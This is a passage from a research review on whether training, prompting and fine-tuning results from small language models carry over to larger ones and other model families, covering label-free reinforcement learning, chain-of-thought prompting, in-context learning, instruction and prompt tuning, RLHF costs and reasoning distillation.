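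### How one model family can mislead

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raises its score by 21 points. If a new label-free reward raises the same model's score by 27 points, the information in that reward may account for only about 6 of them. The rest of the gain depends on what the model learned in pretraining, and may not appear in another model family at any size.

Adding more Qwen models of different sizes does not solve this problem, because they are likely to share many of the same behaviors. A trend that seems to be a general effect of model size may be specific to Qwen. Comparing a small model from one family with a large one from another does not solve it either, because the models differ in pretraining as well as size. Shao and colleagues recommend testing rewards on several model families. Random rewards are an easy control to run within each family.

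When they reran TTRL on ten models, it worked well on Qwen but often brought no gain elsewhere. Zuo and colleagues got better results outside Qwen. On MATH-500, their 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 48.6% to 63.7%, and a Mistral model from 40.8% to 51.0%. The majority reward can therefore help other families, though apparently less dependably than it helps Qwen. It is hard to say which team's result is more typical, because their setups differed and the Llama and Mistral models had already been trained to follow instructions.

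### Collapse in longer runs

Most of these successes come from short runs or small sets of problems. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 problems with the majority reward. At first, training with this reward matched or beat training with known answers. Later, the model's attempts agreed with each other more and more while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Other label-free rewards also failed, one by leading to very short answers and others by leading to endless repetition.

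Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues think that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. This may be why TTRL did well on AIME, which has 30 problems, and it means that such a result is little evidence of how training on a large collection would go.

Model family mattered too. A Llama base model with 8 billion parameters collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion lasted until about step 200. In both same-family pairs He and colleagues compared (1.7 against 4 billion parameters, and 3 against 8 billion), the smaller model lasted longer. They suspect that larger models fit the errors in the reward more quickly.

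This does not necessarily contradict Roy and colleagues, whose smallest model did worst, because the two studies measured different things. A model has to be capable enough at the start for its votes to be useful, but a more capable model may then collapse sooner. If so, a number of steps that is safe for a small model could be too many for a larger one. However, two pairs are weak evidence for a trend, and none of the models in this study had more than 8 billion parameters. Zuo and colleagues used models with up to 32 billion, but only on small test sets.

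Votes from other models may avoid some of these errors, because different models are less likely to make the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested this with fine-tuning on selected solutions instead of reinforcement learning. It reports a gain on MATH-500 of 1.5 points when the model's own majority vote chose the solutions, 4.5 when agreement among different models chose them, and 5.5 when known answers were used. With a 7-billion-parameter model, agreement among different models gave a gain of 8.5 points, about 81% of that model's gain from known answers.

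## Prompting and in-context learning tests across model sizes

Trying a new prompt requires no training, so researchers can run the same prompt on every model in a family and see at what size it starts to help. Researchers developed most prompting techniques on the strongest models of their day, so the main question here is whether those techniques also work on smaller models. The first tests, in 2022 and 2023, suggested that several techniques worked only above a certain number of parameters.

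### Showing a model worked solutions

An ordinary prompt with examples gives a model a few questions with their answers, then the question it has to solve. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote out the reasoning before each answer for eight short maths problems, and compared this prompt with one that gave only the answers. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that three model families solved. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and the sizes of the instruction-tuned GPT-3 models are estimates.

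| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The small models wrote fluent reasoning that did not make sense. Some repeated themselves or never reached an answer. Asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24, while the 540-billion-parameter version first converted the feet to inches and got 8.

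Wei and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning caused the gain. When the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA wrote a row of dots before its answer, it scored 6.4%, about the same as with no reasoning. It scored 6.1% when it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. To improve, the model therefore had to write real steps and then use them, which can only help if most of the steps are right.

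Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only at around 100 billion parameters and hurts most models below 10 billion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called a technique "emergent" if it brings no improvement, or does harm, until the model is large enough.

The threshold was less sharp than that. PaLM already gained 20 points on GSM8K at 62 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 55.1% to 75.2% on a test of whether statements about sport are plausible. The largest GPT-3 model did slightly worse with reasoning on single-step arithmetic problems (88.8% against 90.9%), because it had little room to improve. The size at which the technique starts to help therefore depends on the difficulty of the task, as it does in reinforcement learning with checked answers.

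### Asking for reasoning without examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the worked solutions in the prompt with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". They then used a second prompt to get the model's final answer. With text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

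The sentence needed a stronger model than the worked solutions did. On GSM8K, it raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 7.0% to only 10.5%, while the worked solutions had tripled it. At 540 billion parameters, the sentence raised the score from 12.5% to 43.0%. A weak model can copy the pattern in worked solutions, but with only the sentence, it has to lay out a solution without an example.

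Kojima and colleagues' results also show how much training matters at a given size. They tested three versions of the largest GPT-3, all presumably with 175 billion parameters, on MultiArith.

| Version | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 |

The gain grew from about 16 points to 61 with no known change in model size. The original GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters stayed near 2% with or without the sentence, and five other models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters also stayed below 4%. At the time, the gain seemed to require a larger model, partly because nobody had yet trained models as small as these to reason well.

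### Examples with the labels swapped

Examples in a prompt can also contradict what a model learned in pretraining. Google researchers tested how models handle this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They took classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, and swapped the labels in the examples, so every positive review was labelled "negative". The prompts contained 16 examples of each class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the swap would keep its usual accuracy and one that followed it would score far below the 50% expected from guessing.

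When all the labels were swapped, text-davinci-002's average accuracy over six tasks fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models hardly changed their answers. Reversing every answer would have lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy to 9.7%.

A second test used meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar" as labels, so a model could learn what they meant only from the examples. This change reduced the accuracy of small models much more than that of large ones. On RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another, PaLM scored no better than chance with 8 or 62 billion parameters, but well above chance with 540 billion.

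Size did not explain all of these results either. The original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50% with swapped labels, so the researchers had to count it among the "small" models. Plain PaLM fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, a version fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell below chance at any size. This fine-tuning made the models better at learning meaningless labels but less likely to drop the usual meaning of familiar ones. Instruction tuning does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and still followed swapped labels.

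Other training can restore a model's ability to follow swapped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) fine-tuned models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, so they had to learn each label's meaning from the prompt. At every size tested, these models followed swapped labels much better than instruction-tuned models did, even though the fine-tuning had included no swapped labels.

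In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the swapped-label test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight examples, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B classified 92.5% of short film reviews correctly when the examples' labels were right and 47.4% when they were swapped. Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts cannot make models of this size reverse a label's meaning.

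The evidence supports a weaker claim. The model gave the swapped answer for about half of the reviews, so it behaved more like the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 than like the small models of 2023, which ignored the examples. Its accuracy was still falling as the number of examples rose from one to eight, and the Google team had used 32. More examples might have pushed accuracy well below chance, though Krishna Kumar cites work in which smaller models struggled to reverse labels even with hundreds of examples.

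### Learning from rewards in the prompt

In-context reinforcement learning extends learning from examples by putting the model's own earlier attempts in the prompt, with a score for each. The model then tries again with its weights unchanged. To benefit as a reinforcement learner would, it has to try different things and then favour whatever scored well.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, used a simple game to test whether models explore. A model repeatedly chooses among five buttons, and each press gives a reward of either 1 or 0. One button gives a reward of 1 on 60% of presses and the others on 40%, but the model sees only the results of its own presses. A few unlucky early presses can make the best button look bad, so a good player has to keep trying all five buttons for a while.

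With the most basic prompt and 500 presses, GPT-4 permanently stopped pressing the best button in more than 60% of runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the story, the instructions, the presentation of past results and the answer format. The only combination of model and prompt that worked was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request for a chain of thought, and a summary of each button's average payoff, which outside software had calculated. They also did 40 longer runs of GPT-4 with this prompt, and in 3% of them it never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. Replacing the summary with the raw list of results raised this share to 12%. GPT-3.5 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did worse in all the experiments.

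A year later, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) were much more optimistic in *Reward Is Enough*. They gave models a numerical score after each answer and put all earlier answers and scores into the next prompt. The answers improved as this record grew, even when the model scored its own answers. They concluded that language models carry out reinforcement learning within the prompt.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the scores were responsible. They kept the earlier attempts the same and changed only the scores, which were true, reversed, random or left out. They first had Qwen-3.5-9B build a record of attempts on two sets of programming tasks and in a text-based science game. The model did better with a record than without one in all four conditions. Reversing the scores, so that the worst attempts appeared best, made performance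 only slightly worse.

They then tested six models on the programming tasks, each with a fixed set of five earlier attempts. The table shows the share of tasks on which models did no better when shown the attempts with their true scores than when answering without them.

| Model | No gain on HumanEval+ | No gain on MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 83% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 77% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 63% | 73% |
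| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 37% | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23% | 47% |

The more capable models gained more often, mostly because they were better at using their earlier attempts. Only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and task did better with true scores than with both random and reversed ones, though 14 may be an underestimate because ties count against the true scores. If Kwon and colleagues had measured only the gain from true scores, they might have concluded that larger models are better at reinforcement learning.

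Qwen-3.5-9B uses earlier attempts partly by copying them. When it saw the attempts, 34% of its programs matched one of them, compared with 16% by coincidence when it didn't. Labelling every attempt a failure or telling the model to try something different hardly reduced the copying. Placing the best attempt last in the prompt raised the rate at which the model reproduced it from 3.0% to 13.2%, while the largest change due to the scores was 1.4 percentage points. Attempts with scrambled lines or deliberate syntax errors were about as useful as intact ones, but attempts at a different task were not.

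Both teams' results can be right. The answers in Song and colleagues' experiments may have improved because the record of attempts grew, and scores that a model gives itself could work well if their accuracy matters little. Kwon and colleagues tested no model known to have more than 100 billion parameters, so the strongest models may use the scores.

### Self-correction, Reflexion and ReAct

Several well-known techniques depend on a model's ability to judge its own work or plan its own actions with little or no training for it. In the simplest, self-correction, the model reviews its answer and tries to improve it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that, without outside feedback, one round of self-correction lowered even GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K from 95.5% to 91.5%, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong ones to right.

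Later results for self-correction are better. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) included it as a baseline for two Qwen2.5 models. On the MATH competition problems, it raised accuracy from 55.3% to 57.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 80.5% to 82.5% for the 72-billion one. Taking the most common of five answers did slightly better (58.2% and 83.2%), and on the 32-billion model it used about a third fewer tokens.

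Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds outside feedback. After a failed attempt, such as a program that does not pass its tests, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. With GPT-4, this raised the share of HumanEval programming problems solved from 80% to 91%. With StarChat-beta, an open model of about 16 billion parameters, the share stayed at 26%. A weak model may learn from the tests that its program is wrong but be unable to work out why.

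The notes do have one advantage over showing old attempts. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, replacing the attempts with Reflexion-style notes stopped Qwen-3.5-9B from copying them. This result measures only repetition, not whether the notes helped the model solve the problem.

ReAct (2022), by Yao and colleagues, has a model alternate between reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia. They tested it on PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, using questions that require combining several facts. At the two smaller sizes, prompting with ReAct did worst of the four methods compared, because the models could not learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

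Fine-tuning on 3,000 successful examples reversed this, making ReAct the best of the four methods at the smaller sizes. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 62-billion one with any of the prompts, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model outperformed the 540-billion one with any of them. A team that had tested ReAct only as a prompt on small models would have rejected a method that worked well on them after modest fine-tuning.

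### Whether the thresholds are real

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden gains come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right, and gets each one right with independent probability p. Its chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰, which is 11% at p = 0.80 and 60% at p = 0.95. Steady improvement in p therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score.

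The same arithmetic can make a method appear to work only above some level of model ability. Suppose a prompt raises p by 0.10 in every model. In a weak model, a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 takes the score from 0.1% to 0.6%, which a test with a few hundred questions could easily miss. In a stronger model, a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 takes the score from 11% to 35%. A researcher who missed the first gain would conclude that the prompt works only on the stronger model, although it improved both by the same amount per token.

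This argument explains why a test might miss a gain in a small model, but not why the small model would do worse. The score p¹⁰ always rises with p, so an improvement in p cannot lower the score. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the small models did worse with chain-of-thought prompting on most arithmetic tests.

Such losses could also occur if ability grows gradually, because each written step is another chance to make a mistake. For example, a model might guess the answer correctly 10% of the time but need five correct steps to reach it by reasoning. If it gets each step right 60% of the time, reasoning succeeds 8% of the time, slightly less often than guessing. At 90% per step, reasoning succeeds 59% of the time. Reasoning would then have switched from hurting accuracy to improving it, even though no ability appeared suddenly.

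In swapped-label tests, each answer is a single label, but scoring can still hide gradual change because the model outputs whichever label has the higher probability. If the examples lower the probability of "positive" from 95% to 55%, the answer stays the same and the examples seem to have had no effect. Recording the probabilities would reveal the change, just as it made small models more useful for choosing data recipes in *DataDecide*.

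*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) replied to the scoring argument. It compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, models of different sizes performed at chance until their loss fell below about the same level, and then improved. The pattern remained with smoother scores. If this account is right, the thresholds are real, but a smaller model can cross them by training on enough data to reach the same loss. Like other comparisons by loss, this one works only between models with similar training data.

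The two positions lead to different advice about small experiments. If scoring is the problem, a finer measure could show on a small model that a method will help a large one. If the ability is absent until the loss is low enough, the researcher can't detect it with any measure and needs a proxy model trained to a lower loss. Both are probably true for some tasks, so it makes sense to try the finer measure first, since it takes almost no extra work.

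### How far the threshold has moved

By 2025, a small model could score about as well on GSM8K as a model with hundreds of billions of parameters had in 2022. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 55.3% of the problems before any reinforcement learning. PaLM, with 360 times as many parameters, had solved 56.9% with chain-of-thought prompting.

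Newer models have trained on far more mathematics and written reasoning, including problems much like those in GSM8K, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the test. Familiarity is less likely to explain the AIME score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which learned from long chains of thought. That score shows that even a model this small can use a chain of thought on some difficult problems.

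The claim that chain-of-thought prompting fails below 10 billion parameters is therefore out of date. But a model still has to get most of its steps right, and a small model will fail to do so on harder problems. A developer deciding whether to use the technique on a particular model would learn more from running 100 problems with and without it than from the parameter count.

### Tools that strong models build for weaker ones

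A strong model can organise a weaker model's work in advance. *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023) describes an early version of this approach, AgentInstruct, in which an AI agent writes task instructions for other models to follow. The paper reports tests on Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters over 29 datasets, and says that AgentInstruct's advantage seemed independent of model size. The results support this only for the comparison with step-by-step prompting, where both methods improved by around 6% with each increase in size. Plain prompting improved by only about 2%, so AgentInstruct's lead over it must have grown.

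In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let strong models build a whole harness for a weaker model, meaning the software that prepares its prompts, runs tools and checks its answers. The questions were about what characters in a story believe, such as where someone will look for an object that another person has moved. Each strong model could practise on 195 questions with known answers. The weaker model then used the finished harness on a separate test of 3,900 questions.

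The harnesses raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 48.8% to an average of 76.3%, and the best one raised it to 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a harness. All 57 runs with GPT-5.4-mini improved on its starting score. Even the harnesses that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself added 17 to 22 points, while those built by GPT-5.5, the best builder, added an average of 39.

Much of this improvement came from ordinary code rather than from GPT-5.4-mini. The builders often wrote code that worked out the answer from the text of the question without calling the model. On BigToM, the most regular of the four tests, code answered about 94% of the questions in the runs that recorded this. One harness by Claude Opus 4.7 answered everything with code and scored 87.9%, so it would have scored the same with any other model. Harnesses that relied more on code were generally more accurate. Harnesses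 that made the model write a chain of thought were hardly more accurate than those that didn't (76.5% against 75.8%).

The experiment shows that a strong model can write a program that does part of a narrow task after seeing a few dozen examples of each test. This is useful for running the task cheaply, but it is only partial evidence that a weak model can use a strong model's reasoning. The code might not help much on questions with a less regular structure.

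The harnesses helped the stronger target model less. Five builders worked with both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash. The average gain was 26 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 11 for Gemini, which scored 76.1% without help. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM, where it had started at 49%. The harnesses slightly lowered its average score on two tests where it already did well, and every builder lowered its score on at least one test.

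Qian and colleagues attribute this to how much room for improvement each model had, and report a strong correlation between that room and the gain. The correlation is partly built in, because a low starting score raises both numbers. The losses are better evidence, since they show that rules that help a weak model can hurt a strong one. A harness that works on a small model may therefore need to be removed, or at least retested, if the model is replaced with a larger one.

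Small models' mistakes can also help larger models. Wu and colleagues collected wrong answers from Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and put critiques of them into the prompts of larger Qwen models. With these critiques, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 59.2% on MATH and the 72-billion one scored 84.0%, compared with 55.3% and 80.5% when the prompt contained five correct solutions. This method worked slightly better than taking the most common of several answers, and needed only one answer per question.

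Small and large models of the same family made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, and Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to this similarity. If it holds more widely, a small model could be used to predict where a larger one will go wrong. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, so some of the improvement may come from the content of its critiques and not from the choice of mistakes. Testing critiques of randomly chosen mistakes, or of mistakes by another model family, would help separate the two effects.

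## Fine-tuning methods tried on both small and large models

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can apply the same method to every model in a family. A method may work on the large models and fail on the small ones for at least three reasons. A small model may lack the capacity to represent the knowledge or skills in the fine-tuning data. It may have come out of pretraining without some of the knowledge or behaviors that the method relies on. Or the data, or settings such as the learning rate, may suit only larger models.

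If a small model fails because of the recipe, it should succeed with other data or settings. If it fails because of its starting ability, a better-trained model of the same size should succeed. A lack of capacity is harder to prove, because it means no recipe would work, and nobody can try them all.

### Instruction tuning

Developers use instruction tuning hoping that a model will also follow instructions for tasks it was not trained on. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and sorted them into 12 types of task. To test the model on one type, they trained it without any datasets of that type. Their 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no examples in either model's prompt.

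Wei and colleagues then repeated the experiment at five model sizes. Instruction tuning improved performance on unseen types of task at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made it worse at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might have used up the small models' entire capacity.

They did not test that explanation, and their training settings could instead explain the result. They trained every model for 30,000 steps at the same learning rate, including the smallest and one 325 times its size.

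Later results count against the capacity explanation. In 2022, Google's Flan-T5 models gained from instruction tuning on many more tasks, although the largest has only 11 billion parameters. If 40 tasks had used up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, adding tasks should have made performance worse. *The Flan Collection* (2023) reports that the 2022 training data, which also had new wordings and a mix of prompt types, gave better results than FLAN's original data on tests left out of training, often by a large margin.

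T5 differs from FLAN's base model in architecture and pretraining, so we can't tell from this history whether the extra tasks, the settings or the starting model caused the different results. But models of this size clearly have enough capacity to benefit from instruction tuning. Developers now routinely release instruction-tuned models with 1 billion parameters or fewer.

Small models can gain the most from fine-tuning when they are tested on the task they were trained on. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen coding models on 8,454 programs to work out which functions call which others. Missed calls and false ones both lower the score, and 100 is perfect.

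| Model size | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.5 | 65.1 | 55.6 |
| 7 billion | 27.1 | 68.4 | 41.3 |
| 32 billion | 46.6 | 71.2 | 24.6 |

Many of the small model's errors were bookkeeping mistakes, which the training examples could correct. The large model's remaining errors were more often failures to understand the program, and a few thousand examples reduced those less. The smallest model gained more than twice as much as the largest, so a team that tested only the smallest would have overestimated the gain for the largest.

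### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning trains a few token embeddings directly, rather than choosing words for a prompt, and places them in front of every input. All of the model's own weights stay unchanged. For the 11-billion-parameter T5, a prompt of five tokens has only 20,480 numbers to train.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning on five sizes of T5, using eight language-understanding tasks. Full fine-tuning was better on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion parameters.

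The smaller models were also much more sensitive to the prompt's length and starting values. The largest model did well with a single-token prompt, while most of the others needed around 20 tokens. The starting values made a large difference to small models and almost none to the largest.

Prompt tuning also depended on how the model had been pretrained. T5 had been trained to fill marked gaps in text and had never been trained to write ordinary text. Lester and colleagues therefore pretrained the models further on continuing normal text, for up to a tenth as long as the original pretraining. Without this step, prompt tuning worked on only two of the five sizes. The three middle sizes scored 0% on many tasks because they never produced a valid answer, and the smallest model beat all three. A lack of capacity can't explain that order. The original pretraining had left the models unsuited to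 prompt tuning, and only the largest performed well despite this.

*XPrompt* (2022) modified prompt tuning so that it matched full fine-tuning on every task with a smaller model, T5-XL, which has about 3 billion parameters. The change raised the average score by 3.26% on the next smaller model, 2.96% on T5-XL and 1.88% on the 11-billion-parameter model, so it helped most where ordinary prompt tuning was weakest. The threshold near 10 billion parameters that Lester and colleagues found therefore depended partly on their version of the method. Limited capacity may still explain some of the gap that remained in smaller models.

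### The cost of training from human feedback

Anthropic's early work on assistants found that small models can lose general ability when developers train them to be helpful and harmless. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that simple interventions helped more as models grew and did not harm the large ones.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) went on to use a more intensive method. People chose the better of two answers, and the team trained a "preference model" to predict those choices, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They compared models before and after this training on seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

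With no examples in the prompt, small models did worse after the training, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better. With examples, the two large models scored about the same before and after. This suggests that the training mainly taught them to understand questions without needing examples. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

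Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) points out that developers might not adopt a safety method with a high alignment tax. If Anthropic had tested only small models, it could have rejected training with human feedback because of a loss that disappeared in larger models.

Bai and colleagues suggest that size mattered because larger models forget less when they learn something new, and they cite earlier work showing this. But their recipe may also have contributed. They used reinforcement learning alone, whereas OpenAI mixed pretraining text into this stage to prevent such losses. Testing that remedy on Anthropic's small models would have helped to separate the two explanations. The experiment shows that the loss depended on size under one recipe in 2022, but not that it is unavoidable in small models.

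### Short solutions for small students

Distillation from a strong model worked better than reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, but a much smaller student model may not learn as well from the same teacher.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten student models on teacher models' solutions to problems from the MATH training set. One comparison was between QwQ-32B-Preview, which writes long reasoning with many checks and changes of approach, and an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, which writes short solutions. The other was between Qwen teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each comparison used only problems that both teachers had solved. The table shows the students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

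| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
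| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and every larger student did better with long ones. There is less evidence that small students do better with weaker teachers. The 3-billion-parameter teacher was better only for the three smallest students, and its lead with the 1.5-billion-parameter student was 0.8 points. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by about 0.7 points.

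Small student models trained on long solutions often failed to stop generating text. In one example, a 3-billion-parameter student kept repeating the same reasoning. Its answers averaged about 3,400 tokens, compared with 580 after training on short solutions. The tokens whose ranking changed most during training were mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "but".

Li and colleagues attribute small models' trouble with long solutions to limited learning capacity, but some of their own results suggest that it depends on starting ability, because they show differences that parameter count doesn't explain. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble than the general model of the same size, and small base models had more trouble than small instruction-tuned ones.

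To remedy this, they proposed mixing one long solution with every four short ones. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on this mixture averaged 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. A similar mixture of solutions from the large and small teachers did almost as well.

### More examples and fewer updates

Li and colleagues used only a few thousand examples. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, tested whether small models need more. They fine-tuned nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 8,000 to 220,000 long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then averaged each model's scores on three mathematics tests.

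With 8,000 examples, scores dropped in every model family. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model kept only about a quarter of its original score, and even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 50% to 45%. With more examples, the models improved again. The 14-billion model passed its original score at 16,000 examples and the 1.5-billion model at 32,000. Two of the smallest models were still below their original scores after 220,000 examples. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 11%, down from 14%, and the Gemma model scored 15%, down from 24%.

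Luo and colleagues think the models learned the style of long reasoning before its substance. After training on 8,000 examples, the Qwen models reflected on their own work in about 75% of their answers, up from under 5%. On simple arithmetic, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, while its accuracy fell by 30%. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to errors accumulating over the extra steps, as can happen with chain-of-thought prompting.

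However, the batch size rose with the amount of data, from 8 examples to 128. This kept every run at roughly 3,000 to 4,000 updates, but each update in the largest runs averaged across 16 times as many solutions as in the smallest. Noisier updates in the smaller runs may therefore have caused part of the initial drop.

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) found more direct evidence that the recipe matters. They repeated Li and colleagues' experiment with the same data and settings, but also tested the students before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the students worse, so the teacher that looked better in the earlier comparison had often just harmed its student less.

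Kajitsuka and colleagues also found a flaw in the test of the mixing remedy. Li and colleagues had used batches ten times as large for the mixture as for the single-teacher runs, so the model trained on the mixture received a tenth as many updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used the larger batches for every run on a 7-billion-parameter student, solutions from the large teacher alone worked at least as well as the mixture. They did not repeat this check on the 3-billion-parameter student for which Li and colleagues had reported the gains, but their result makes it hard to credit those gains to the mixing.

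For a fairer test, they chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the students had a lot to learn, with the teachers at least 30 percentage points ahead. These included sorting words and completing sequences of brackets. Each student could train on every problem its teacher had solved. Across students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, those trained on long solutions now averaged 69.1%, and those trained on short ones 68.1%. Students averaged 68.0% with the 72-billion-parameter teacher and 67.5% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

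Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that stronger teachers are usually the better choice when they are much better at the task. But the weaker of the two Qwen teachers was still better for the smallest students on eight of the 11 tasks where distillation worked. When both teachers had to use the same problems, students of the 14-billion-parameter teacher did slightly better on average (65.7% against 64.3%). A strong teacher helped mainly by producing more correct solutions. The long solutions put small students at a disadvantage on only two of ten tasks.

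The results for a 0.5-billion-parameter student are the clearest sign that size alone doesn't decide the outcome. On multi-step arithmetic, its accuracy rose from 27% to 58% with the 14-billion-parameter teacher and to 89% with the 72-billion-parameter teacher. On counting objects, long solutions cut its accuracy from 48% to 26%. These are single runs with about 100 questions each, but the differences are large.

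These results support the view that the training recipe caused much of the damage in the original experiment, and that starting ability explains part of the difference between students. The 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had already shown that a model of that size has enough capacity for long reasoning. Capacity could plausibly still limit smaller models on hard mathematics. But Luo and colleagues found that, after training on 128,000 long solutions, the 0.5-billion-parameter model could recover through reinforcement learning and end up 13% above the baseline. Starting reinforcement learning after only 8,000 long solutions gave worse results than starting it without any.

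### Choosing a teacher for a particular student

More recent work measures how well a teacher suits a particular student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that neither a teacher's size nor its reasoning scores reliably predicted how much a student would improve. Teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 was often a poor teacher for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, but a 4-billion-parameter teacher could also fail with a 14-billion-parameter student. Solutions from an unfamiliar model family often worked less well.

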